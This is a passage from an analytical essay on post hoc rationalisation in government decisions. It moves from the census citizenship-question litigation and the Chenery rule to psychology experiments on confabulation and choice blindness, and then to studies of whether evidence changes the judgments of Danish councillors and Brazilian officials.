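| People with records | About 295 million | About 9.5 million false claims of citizenship that contradict good records |
| People without records who would answer | About 22 million | About 500,000 false answers, with no way to tell which they are |
| People without records who would not answer | Over 13 million | Nothing, and the false answers from others would make the model less accurate |

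The Bureau also estimated that the question would stop about 630,000 households from returning the form. Someone who mainly wanted good data for voting-rights cases should have found the Bureau's offer attractive. Breyer added that the government had enforced the Voting Rights Act with sample data since 1965, and that nobody had identified a case where this caused a problem.

Ross replied that the Bureau's model did not exist yet and that records were missing for more than a tenth of the population. Roberts thought this judgment was reasonable. An official can distrust his experts, as some of Bush's advisers distrusted the weapons inspectors in Iraq. But such distrust doesn't explain why the Justice Department, which supposedly needed the data, refused to discuss the alternative.

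Ross might not have added the citizenship question without the December letter, which is presumably why his staff spent so long looking for somebody to send one. But the letter's importance to the outcome doesn't mean that voting rights were his motive.

### The case against looking for pretext

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, thought the Court had not shown that the stated reason was a pretext. In his view, a court could call a reason pretextual only if it "did not factor at all" in the decision, and the papers showed at most that Ross had several reasons. Thomas took Comstock's approach to Homeland Security as a sign that officials thought citizenship data would be useful for immigration policy too. Officials often want something before they collect arguments for it, and they may come to believe some of those arguments.

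This is a serious objection, because a person can start wanting a policy for one reason and go on wanting it for another. Ross made his formal decision in March 2018, three months after the letter arrived. By then he might have come to believe that the question would help minority voters, even if he had not considered them in early 2017. Thomas also pointed out that Ross had changed his plan after hearing from the Bureau, agreeing to use government records alongside the question.

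That change is weaker evidence than Thomas thought, because Ross gave way on the records but never on the question, which he had wanted from the beginning. Thomas had a better reply about the refused meeting. He wrote that the Bureau's staff wanted to talk the Justice Department out of its request, so the department's officials may have thought the meeting would be a waste of time. Six of the department's lawyers had written or reviewed the letter, and it is unlikely that all of them thought its contents were worthless.

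Even so, Thomas took the evidence one piece at a time and found an innocent explanation for each. The pieces are more persuasive together, since it would be odd for a department that really needed data to show no interest until another department asked it to, let that department help with its letter, and then turn down the data. The voting-rights reason probably had little or no influence on Ross's decision. Thomas wanted proof that it had none, which would be almost impossible to provide, as he more or less admitted.

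Thomas's warning about the consequences is harder to dismiss. Nearly every important government decision involves political pressure, unhappy staff and opponents who suspect the worst. Thomas gave the example of the rules on internet providers that a federal commission adopted in 2015. A dissenting commissioner said the commission had passed them only because President Obama had told it to. If judges accepted such accusations easily, opponents could hold up any policy by demanding officials' emails and testimony. Thomas also complained that a suspicious judge could make ordinary paperwork look like a conspiracy.

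Justice Samuel Alito went further, saying judges had no business asking whether Ross's reasons were his "real reasons", according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. In *The Census and the Constitution*, DeMuth (2020) thought it would be disastrous for judges to review decisions for their "genuineness".

Roberts tried to limit the ruling's reach by calling the circumstances unusual and saying that courts should rarely see so full a record. A judge normally needs a strong showing of bad faith before looking beyond the official file, and Roberts said the trial judge had ordered that search too early. He still accepted the order because of the later papers, which is a little awkward, since the search was then justified partly by evidence that came to light after the judge had allowed it.

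The ruling also gives officials an incentive to hide their reasoning better. A more careful secretary could list four reasons instead of one, avoid email, and ask another department by telephone to request the question. He would probably win in court. But he would also have to look for reasons that could survive scrutiny, and he might realise while looking that he had no good ones.

### The redistricting files

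The trial judge found that Ross had acted for reasons "unknown but unrelated" to the Voting Rights Act, although many of Ross's critics thought they knew what those reasons were. A court can therefore find that a stated reason is false without finding the true one.

Thomas Hofeller, a Republican expert on drawing electoral districts, died in 2018, and his daughter later found his computer files. In an unpublished 2015 study, he had examined the effect of drawing districts with equal numbers of adult citizens instead of equal numbers of people. He concluded that the change would help Republicans and non-Hispanic whites, and that states could not make it unless the census asked about citizenship. The challengers said that wording from his files had reached the Justice Department through an adviser to the Commerce Department. The Justice Department denied that his study had played any part in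 its letter.

On 12 June 2019 the challengers asked the Supreme Court to send the case back to a lower court, if necessary, to consider this evidence, according to NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*. The Court ruled two weeks later without deciding what the files proved.

Unlike the voting-rights reason, Hofeller's study would explain why someone wanted citizenship figures for every block. But it shows only what Hofeller wanted. To show that Ross wanted the same thing, the challengers would have needed evidence that he knew about the plan and cared about it. The trial judge, who ruled before the files came out, had found no proof that Ross intended to discriminate.

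Critics also suspected a second political motive, which is often confused with Hofeller's. If immigrants refused to fill in the form, states where many of them live could lose seats and money. WRAL reported a government prediction that the question would cause an undercount of about 6.5 million people, which could reduce Democratic representation. Such a plan would work best if noncitizens didn't respond, whereas Hofeller's needed them to answer truthfully. A Republican strategist might have welcomed both results, but the two motives need separate evidence.

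The Justice Department announced on 2 July 2019 that the form would not include the question, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). President Trump kept looking for a way to add it. On 5 July he told reporters that the government needed the question for several purposes, and the first he named was drawing districts. He gave up on 11 July and ordered other departments to send their citizenship records to Commerce, which was close to what the Census Bureau had recommended. His remark about districts is good evidence of his own reasons that July, but weaker evidence of Ross's reasons in 2017.

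### Judging an agency on the reasons it gave

American courts' rule about late reasons dates from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), long before Ross. A company's managers had bought its shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, refused to let them profit and said that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court disagreed with the Commission's interpretation of those decisions. The Commission's lawyers then argued that its expertise supported the same result, but the Court would not consider an argument on which the Commission had not relied.

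Under the Chenery rule, a court judges an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. If those grounds fail, the agency has to decide again, even if its lawyers have since thought of better ones. Lawyers call these late arguments "post hoc rationalizations", but they mean something narrower than psychologists do. The court will not accept a late reason even if it is sincere and was in the official's mind all along.

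The rule mattered a great deal in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), which concerned DACA, a programme President Obama created in 2012 to protect people who had come to the country illegally as children. About 700,000 people depended on it for permission to stay and work. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, decided to end the programme because the attorney general had told her it was illegal. After a judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memo in June 2018 that defended Duke's decision and added policy reasons, including discouraging illegal immigration.

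Roberts, again writing for a majority of five, refused to consider the new reasons. He said Nielsen could either explain Duke's original reasons more fully or make a new decision, with reasons of her own, and follow the proper steps. Instead, she had left Duke's decision in place and defended it on different grounds. He found that Duke's memo alone did not justify the decision, because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or how far people had built their lives around the programme.

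Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule was meant to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, whereas Nielsen ran the department. His objection has some force, since she could have signed a new decision with the same reasons and the Court would have had to consider them. The majority thought a new decision was different because it requires an official to take responsibility, and because people affected by a policy should not have to fight reasons that keep changing.

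The Chenery rule stops an agency from defending a decision with reasons it adds later, but an agency can comply by preparing its justification in advance. Ross's voting-rights reason satisfied the rule because he gave it in the memo announcing his decision, even though his staff had found it after he made up his mind. To reject it, the Court had to ask whether it was genuine, which Chenery does not require.

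The rule also can't stop an agency from reaching the result it wants. After losing in 1943, the Securities and Exchange Commission reconsidered the managers' case, reached the same result and justified it by citing its own experience. The Court upheld that decision in 1947, so the managers may have gained little from their earlier win.

The losing side can at least gain a delay, which is sometimes enough. The government had said that it needed to finalise the census form by the end of June 2019, so Ross had almost no time for a second attempt. DACA was still in force when Trump left office in January 2021. The rule also makes officials commit to a reason that others can check. The Commission had at first passed off a choice as a legal requirement, but its second explanation was open to criticism as a policy.

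### The question returns with a new reason

Trump returned to the subject in his second term, calling in August 2025 for a new census that would leave out people in the country illegally. NPR (2026) reported in February that the Census Bureau planned to use a form with a citizenship question in a test of about 155,000 households.

On 10 September, the Census Bureau published a much larger plan for the 2030 census, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). It would exclude noncitizens without permanent residency from the count that divides House seats among the states. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), this group includes refugees and asylum seekers, and the Bureau also suggested adding a citizenship question. In *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered*, Schneider (2026) wrote only that the form would "possibly" ask about legal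 status. The Bureau would also stop asking about race and ethnicity.

The stated reason has changed from the Voting Rights Act to a reading of the Constitution, which requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each State". Since 1790 the government has taken this to mean people who usually live there. The Bureau now argues that living somewhere in this sense involves "an element of allegiance", which it says people without permanent residency lack. It takes the idea from a 1992 Supreme Court case in which allegiance was a ground for counting soldiers and officials posted abroad. That decision does not obviously allow the Bureau to use allegiance to leave out people who are in the country.

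The new plan casts further doubt on the old reason. A voting-rights case of the sort described in the 2017 letter depends on how many adult citizens belong to a minority group, and a census that asked about citizenship but not race could not provide that number by itself. The question may therefore return without the purpose that supposedly made it necessary in 2018. But the proposal is better evidence of what Trump's administration wants now than of what Ross was thinking in 2017, because Ross is no longer commerce secretary and a government's aims can change in eight years.

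It would also be harder to call the new reason a pretext, because the Bureau is openly proposing to change who counts towards political power, which is roughly what critics accused Ross of secretly wanting to do. Trump tried in July 2020 to exclude people in the country illegally when dividing up seats, and the Florida Attorney General has petitioned the Bureau for a similar change, citing allegiance. Some still think the proposal has a hidden purpose. Schneider quotes the political scientist Philip Rocco, who called it a story about "manipulating legislative districts, not immigration policy".

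The public sent in 149,928 comments before the 2 November deadline, according to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026). Six former directors of the Bureau were among those who commented (The Census Project, *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors*, 2026). The Bureau must send Congress its list of subjects by April 2027 and the exact questions a year later.

The rule was not final in mid-November, but Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expected the administration to adopt it almost unchanged, perhaps restoring the questions on race and ethnicity to show that it had considered the comments. Opponents could then sue over the short comment period or argue that the rule contradicts the Constitution. The 2019 ruling may not help them much, because it lets officials have partisan motives as long as their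 stated reason is also real. So the judges would mostly have to decide whether the Constitution allows the government to leave these people out.

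## Experiments on how people explain their own choices

Wilbur Ross's staff knew they were looking for a justification for the census question, but people who confabulate don't know their explanation is false, so their private papers rarely reveal it. Researchers can sometimes show that a sincere explanation is wrong by running an experiment in which they control what influences a choice, or even what people think they chose.

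### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When asked directly whether position had affected them, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

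Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by inferring plausible causes, not by observing the real ones through introspection. People asked why they preferred a pair of stockings may cite the weave because it seems a plausible reason, whereas the pair's position on the table does not. On this theory, people are often right about their reasons, but only when the real influence is one they would have guessed anyway.

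Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file about a job applicant and varying five details, such as whether she had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects on their ratings of her intelligence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people, who guessed how such details would affect them without reading the file, did about as well on intelligence and about as badly on the other ratings. If outsiders can guess people's reasons about as accurately as those people can report them, people probably have no special access to their own reasons.

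Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies did not show that people could never explain their choices accurately. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted.

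The false explanations may also have been partly true. In another of the studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. The pair made them more likely to say "Tide", but they explained the answer with remarks like "My mother uses Tide". Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 per cent to 20 per cent. About half of the students who gave an expected answer would therefore have given it anyway, and their explanations could have been right. The others may have needed both the word pair and the reason they gave.

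In *Stranger than Fiction*, an account of everyday confabulation, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) suggests that three shoppers could all say they chose the brightest stockings and mean different things. The right-hand pair looks brighter to the first shopper, so she gives her actual reason but has a false belief about the stockings. The second chooses because of position and comes up with the brightness only when asked, which is confabulation. The third takes "Why did you choose these?" as a request to defend the choice, and offers a good reason for liking stockings without claiming that it was why she chose them.

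Bortolotti thinks confabulation is the most plausible reading of the experiment. But politicians are often in the third shopper's position, since a reporter who asks a president why he went to war usually expects him to defend the war. His answer may be a poor guide to his motives even if he knows exactly what they are.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might accurately remember comparing the fabrics without knowing why the comparison favoured the pair on the right. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with politicians, because people who accuse them of rationalising are talking about what caused their choices.

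More recent experiments suggest that people know more about how they choose than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home and the traffic nearby. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared their answers with weights calculated from their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did.

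The two sets of results are compatible. In the newer experiments, researchers gave participants a list of the possible influences and told them to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody had listed "being on the right" as an attribute of the stockings in the earlier experiment. People may know fairly well how they weighed the things they deliberately considered, yet miss an influence that never occurred to them.

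### Defending the opposite answer

In the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues from Lund University got people to explain opinions they had not expressed (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). They built on "choice blindness", the finding that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps what they chose for something else. They asked people in Malmö and Lund how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, including one that petrol taxes should rise.

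While each participant filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in a glue-backed sheet with answers that favoured the opposite coalition, and hid it under a notebook. When the participant returned the form, the experimenter put the notebook on top of it, and the false answers stuck over the real ones.

The researchers altered answers in this way for 113 people, an average of 6.8 each, and left the answers of another 47 alone. They then asked participants to explain some of their views. Someone who had wanted a higher petrol tax might have to say why it should be lower. On average, people had to explain four altered answers and corrected about one (22 per cent overall). Almost half corrected none. Those who corrected an answer said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick.

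Many participants gave knowledgeable and coherent arguments for the reversed position. These arguments are clearer evidence of confabulation than the answers in the stocking experiment, because a reason for lowering a tax cannot explain why someone has just asked to raise it. People who called themselves politically engaged were no better at noticing the changes.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people have no real opinions. Most people know some arguments for and against a tax, and a form that seems to carry their own marks is quite good evidence of what they said five minutes earlier. A participant could be wrong about why she marked the form and still find the argument she gave fairly convincing.

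Finally, the experimenter added up the answers into a score showing which coalition the participant favoured, and asked again how they intended to vote. Hall and colleagues reported that 48 per cent of participants were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes 12 per cent who were undecided before and after. Ten per cent switched from one coalition to the other, and 19 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. About half of the people whose voting intention did not change said they had ignored the score because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

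### Whether it lasts, and whether people really miss it

Some of the same researchers later tested whether the false answers had a lasting effect. For *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues gave 140 people at Lund University a tablet survey that moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out and confirmed each answer, while the others also had to explain it. Participants accepted about half of the alterations.

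| Answers | On the opposite side minutes later | On the opposite side about a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

People who accepted an answer changed their opinions more if they had also argued for it. Minutes later, opinions had shifted by about 17 points on a 100-point scale among those who only confirmed the answer and about 26 among those who explained it. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. Jervis argued that leaders come to believe what their policy requires, and arguing for the policy could be one way this happens. A minister who defends a policy every day may come to believe a reason that had nothing to do with her decision.

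The result about arguing has a weakness, however. The researchers randomly chose who had to explain their answers, but not who accepted the false ones. People were more likely to correct an answer when it was extreme and they were confident of it, so the accepted answers were often weak opinions to begin with. When the researchers counted all the altered answers in the first experiment, including the corrected ones, having to explain them made no clear difference.

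Researchers have also found it harder to replicate changes in people's votes than to fool people about their answers. A week before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, sent three trained magicians into the streets of Buenos Aires to secretly alter people's answers. Participants noticed 40 per cent of the alterations they had to explain, but none of those who supported a candidate switched. In an online version that more than 3,000 people finished, 5 per cent of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

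A more basic criticism is that many participants do notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had people choose between pairs of pictures, and sometimes asked them to explain why they had chosen a picture they had actually rejected. With colour photographs, participants pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When told about the manipulation afterwards, they correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything.

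Ten of the 41 participants in that experiment never pointed out a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. They did this to be cooperative, but an observer would have mistaken their reasons for confabulation.

Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to sleight of hand with paper, where it is harder to blame a computer. The effect was also weaker with black-and-white faces, where participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Politeness is a weaker explanation for the follow-up results in the political experiments, because someone who knew that the tablet had changed her answer would have little reason to repeat the false opinion on a paper form six days later. Tact probably explains some of the participants'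 silence in the Swedish studies, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Reasoning backwards from a war

People also invent reasons for choices their leaders have made. In October 2004, many Americans still believed that Saddam Hussein had been behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The usual explanation was that the Bush administration had encouraged the belief. In *There Must Be a Reason*, Prasad, Perrin and colleagues (2009) suspected that some voters had instead inferred his involvement from the fact that the country had gone to war with him.

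The researchers posted 1,062 surveys to voters in strongly Republican precincts, mostly white and poorer than average, and received 246 usable replies. Of the respondents, 73 per cent said that Saddam had been directly responsible for the attacks or had given substantial help. The researchers then interviewed 84 people in Illinois and North Carolina, and analysed the interviews with the 49 who supported Bush and had expressed this belief.

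The researchers showed each interviewee two newspaper articles. One reported that the official commission on the attacks had found no evidence against Saddam, and the other quoted Bush denying that his administration had ever said Saddam helped to organise the attacks. The researchers expected people who had simply been misinformed to change their minds, especially when the correction came from a president they trusted.

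One person did. Seven said they had never believed in the link, and at least one of them had confused Iraq with Afghanistan. Nearly a third moved on to other reasons for the war. Others argued back, declined to discuss it or said they were entitled to their opinion.

Seven of the 49 interviewees clearly reasoned backwards, from the invasion to a reason for it, which Prasad and colleagues call "inferred justification". Just after hearing Bush's denial, one said of Saddam that "if Bush thinks he did it then he did it". Another did not think the government had just "spun around" and picked a country to invade.

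Seven people are too few to estimate how common this was, and only a quarter of the surveys came back. The researchers interviewed only Bush supporters, though they expected that they would have found similar reasoning among Bill Clinton's supporters during the Lewinsky scandal. They also acknowledge that, because the interviews took place so long after the invasion, they may show why people kept the belief rather than how they came to hold it. Bush's statement was also a poor test, because he denied having made a claim, which is not quite the same as saying that the claim was false.

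Reasoning backwards from a decision to its grounds can be sensible. Presidents see secret intelligence, so a citizen who trusts one may sensibly assume he has grounds for a war. The mistake was to keep assuming this after the president had disowned those grounds. Similarly, a junior transport official who learns that a branch line will close may assume the line is dangerous and write a sincere memo about safety, even though safety played no part in the minister's decision.

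### What rationalisation might be for

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. A person who expects a challenge looks for reasons that others will accept, whether or not those reasons produced the choice. People reason one-sidedly, which makes them poor at examining their own views, but this does less harm in a discussion, where someone else supplies the other side. Mercier and Sperber noted that only about one person in ten working alone solves a well-known four-card logic puzzle, while small groups that talk it over usually do much better.

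Mercier later tested the idea with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the Swedish researchers, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall. They asked people to justify their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who did not recognise the argument as their own rejected it.

Critics of Mercier and Sperber's theory argue that people also reason alone, about matters they never expect to discuss, and that groups whose members already agree often become more extreme. It is hard to test what an ability evolved for, and the theory is easy to misuse against politicians. Mercier and Sperber think that people are fairly good at recognising other people's strong arguments, and that reasons therefore do change decisions, though more often the listener's than the speaker's.

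The psychologist Fiery Cushman suggested in 2020 that people can also learn from rationalising. Habits, instincts and social norms often guide behaviour without any calculation, but they may contain useful information. Suppose a minister of transport turns down a contractor on instinct and then tells herself that the firm is unreliable. Her explanation is a fiction, because she didn't reason her way to the decision. But if years of late deliveries formed her instinct, her belief about the firm is true, and she can use it the next time she chooses a contractor.

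People can learn from rationalising an instinct only when the instinct is sound. Bortolotti imagines a company director who hires Tim over Arya and cites his greater experience, although Arya has just as much. If the real cause was a bias against women, the director has learned something false about Arya and may trust the bias more in future. The Swedish participants had no instinct to learn from, since they were explaining marks somebody else had made. Cushman can answer that a useful habit of mind may still fail when a researcher sets out to fool people, but his theory leaves open how often it fails in ordinary life.

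Both accounts could be right about different cases. Lyndon Johnson gave Martin Luther King Jr. and Gerald Ford different reasons for sending troops to Vietnam, as one would expect if reasons are for persuading people. Strandberg's participants kept some of their new opinions for a week, when nobody was asking them to defend anything, which fits Cushman's idea that people adopt the reasons they invent.

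### From shoppers to presidents

Most of these participants were making quick choices with nothing at stake. Governments may take months over a decision, write their arguments down and debate them with rivals. If an aide had changed Johnson's order in July 1965 from sending troops to withdrawing them, he and his generals would have noticed. The Swedish experiments on swapped answers are therefore a poor guide to whether leaders know what they decided. It is less certain that leaders know why they decided it, since an order seldom records all the reasons.

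Politicians probably know their own reasons better when a memorandum sets out the options and their drawbacks, because it resembles the tables of homes in the study by Morris and colleagues, where people knew their own reasons fairly well. John McNaughton put percentages on America's aims in Vietnam, much as those participants did for kitchens and traffic. But the researchers could check each participant's figures against 100 choices, and no president makes 100 comparable decisions about war. Memoranda also tend to leave out influences that officials would find embarrassing or would never suspect, such as a wish to look tough or the order in which an adviser presented the options.

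Rivals help only if they disagree about the decision itself. George Ball argued for leaving Vietnam, so Johnson had to hear the weaknesses of his own case, although he may already have made up his mind. But two senior officials said there was never a debate before the invasion of Iraq about whether to go to war. Months of discussion among people who agree may only give them more practice at defending the policy, and Strandberg's results suggest that such practice could strengthen their belief in it.

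Researchers have also run experiments on elected politicians, but these tested how politicians treat evidence rather than whether they know their own motives. No experiment can therefore show how often leaders confabulate. Assuming they always do would make the accusation impossible to rebut, as Ernest Jones's method did. A critic still needs evidence that something other than the stated reason led to the particular decision.

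The experiments show that sincerity is weak evidence that a leader's stated reason led to the decision, especially in memoirs and late interviews, because by then leaders have been explaining the decision for years.

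## Experiments on whether evidence moves politicians

If politicians always reached their conclusions before finding reasons for them, new evidence might change what they said but not what they did. Researchers have tested this on officials in Denmark, Brazil and the United States. Danish councillors often misread figures that contradicted their political views, but Brazilian mayors changed their estimates fairly readily, and some also changed a policy. In the United States, city departments often dropped an idea even after their own trial had shown that it worked.

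### A table about two schools

For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues emailed a survey to all 2,445 Danish city councillors in November 2014, and 954 replied. Danish councils are responsible for schools, childcare and care for the elderly, and councillors regularly argue about whether private firms should provide these services. The researchers first asked the councillors for their views on this. Later they showed some of them a table of parents' opinions about two schools, told them the figures were invented, and asked which school performed better.

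| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The public school has more than twice as many satisfied parents, but it is also bigger. To answer correctly, a councillor has to work out that 77 per cent of parents are satisfied at the public school (107 out of 139) and 84 per cent at the private school (47 out of 56). Someone who compares only the numbers of satisfied parents will wrongly choose the public school.

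Other councillors saw the same figures with the labels swapped, so the public school came out ahead. Still others saw the figures labelled only "School A" and "School B". The researchers also gave a separate group of councillors a similar task about road maintenance.

With neutral labels, between 73 and 77 per cent of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no significant difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84 to 98 per cent of the councillors whose views the figures supported most strongly answered correctly, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views the figures contradicted most strongly. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, where the public road supplier did better, it went in the same direction but could have been chance.

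The political labels made some councillors more accurate and others less accurate, which suggests that some of them were not really reading the table. Suppose that a third of the councillors with the strongest views simply name the side they prefer, and the rest get the figures right 75 per cent of the time, as people do with neutral labels. Then 83 per cent will be right when the figures favour their side (the third who didn't look, plus three-quarters of the others), and 50 per cent when the figures go against it. The researchers' results were close to this. A gap this large is therefore compatible with most councillors having read the table honestly, although everyone may instead have been slightly biased.

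Some councillors may have read the table correctly and still given the wrong answer. One might have worked out the percentages but refused to write that a private school was better. Baekgaard and colleagues cite research suggesting that partisans often treat a factual survey question as a chance to give an opinion. Another councillor might have known a good deal about real private schools and let that influence the answer, although the researchers had asked for a judgment based only on the table.

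Two years later, 1,006 members of the Danish public took the same survey. They were biased about schools but not clearly about roads, and overall they did not differ significantly from the councillors. Experience with official figures had evidently not protected the councillors from bias.

Misreading a table is motivated reasoning, not post hoc rationalisation, because the councillors had not yet decided anything. But it could easily lead to rationalisation. A councillor who votes to hire a private firm and cites the figures may sincerely believe they persuaded her, when her opinion of private firms had determined how she read the figures.

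### When more evidence did not help

A politician might reasonably remain unconvinced by a single table, so the researchers also varied how much evidence the councillors saw. The councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation for patients leaving hospital, using results for one, three or five kinds of injury. In one version, the public provider had succeeded with 206 patients with a knee ligament injury and failed with 69, while the private provider had succeeded with 106 and failed with 21. Each additional injury showed about the same difference in success rates, roughly 83 per cent against 75.

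Baekgaard and colleagues expected the extra lines to make councillors' prior views matter less. Instead, when the private provider did better, the extra lines widened the gap in accuracy between the councillors who most liked the answer and those who most disliked it. The gap was 28 percentage points with one line and 50 with five. Most of the increase came from councillors who liked the answer, whose accuracy rose from about 77 to 92 per cent, while the accuracy of those who disliked it hardly changed.

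Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, described these results for a wider audience in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. The headline's claim that politicians "double down" when given more evidence goes too far. The extra evidence failed to persuade councillors who disliked it, but there is no good evidence that it pushed them further away, and the widening of the gap was not statistically significant when the public provider did better. Dahlmann and Petersen thought that evidence does eventually affect politicians' attitudes, because few Danish politicians can stay credible enough to win elections if they keep denying something unambiguous. A survey that takes a few minutes could not detect such a slow change.

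### Having to justify an answer

Politicians have to defend their decisions in debates and interviews, which might make them more careful. Studies of ordinary people give this idea some support. Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested it on 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public, using a similar table about two suppliers of care for the elderly. They told some participants beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better.

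The table shows the estimated share of correct answers among people for whom the figures were most unwelcome and most welcome.

| Group | Unwelcome figures | Welcome figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |

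Having to justify their answers made the councillors more biased. It seems to have made the public less biased, though that change on its own could have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

Laziness doesn't seem to be the explanation. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors compared two schools by clicking on boxes to reveal information. Those who had to justify their answer spent 29 seconds reading, compared with 24 seconds for the others. If councillors also worked harder on the table about elderly care, they used the extra effort to defend their side.

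In Christensen and Moynihan's data, the members of the public most interested in politics reacted least like politicians, becoming less biased when they had to give reasons, so political interest probably doesn't explain the politicians' reaction. The job may be a better explanation. Voters and rivals punish politicians for inconsistency, so a politician who is asked to justify an answer may prepare to defend an established position. The requirement to give reasons had no effect on councillors who had first won office a year earlier, but a clear effect on those who had served for at least five years. This could mean that councillors learn the habit, or that those who already have it are more likely to stay in office.

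The written arguments come closest to showing rationalisation. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these supported their side. When the figures went against them, they more often brought up something else, such as fairness or staff training. Because the researchers had assigned the figures at random, councillors who got unfavourable ones had no more reason to care about fairness than the others did. Some of them apparently cited fairness, which may be a good reason in itself, because the figures did not support their side.

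Christensen and Moynihan did not design the study to compare new and experienced councillors, so these last findings are tentative. The councillors also wrote for an imaginary opponent who could not reply. Mercier and Sperber think one-sided reasoning does less harm when somebody answers back, as someone would in a real council meeting.

### What Brazilian officials paid to know

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging findings from Brazil than the Danish results, which might suggest that politicians want research mainly to support their existing positions. The researchers recruited 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018.

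The researchers described programmes that support young children's development and asked each official how much such a programme would raise children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could then give some up to see the result of a real study from Colombia, Jamaica or the United States. Officials offered 45 tickets on average, worth about $36 by the researchers' rough conversion, and 99 per cent offered at least one. They offered about 9 per cent more for large studies than for small ones.

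Officials who want a study aren't necessarily open to persuasion. As Hjort and colleagues point out, they might buy research only to persuade other people and leave their own opinion unchanged. So the researchers asked participants for a second estimate after showing them the result. They gave most participants a result for free, whatever they had offered, to avoid learning only about the keenest officials.

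On average, officials combined their old estimate with the new result:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study's result

Here w is the weight an official puts on the study, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who fully adopts its finding. The average was about one third. An official who had expected a gain of 0.5 standard deviations, a common unit for comparing test scores, and then saw a study that found 0.2 would typically revise their estimate to about 0.4.

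Officials' responses varied widely around the average. About 28 per cent did not change their estimates at all, and 15 per cent moved away from the result. Some of this may be rounding, since the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1. The researchers found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought and, if anything, officials gave such results less weight.

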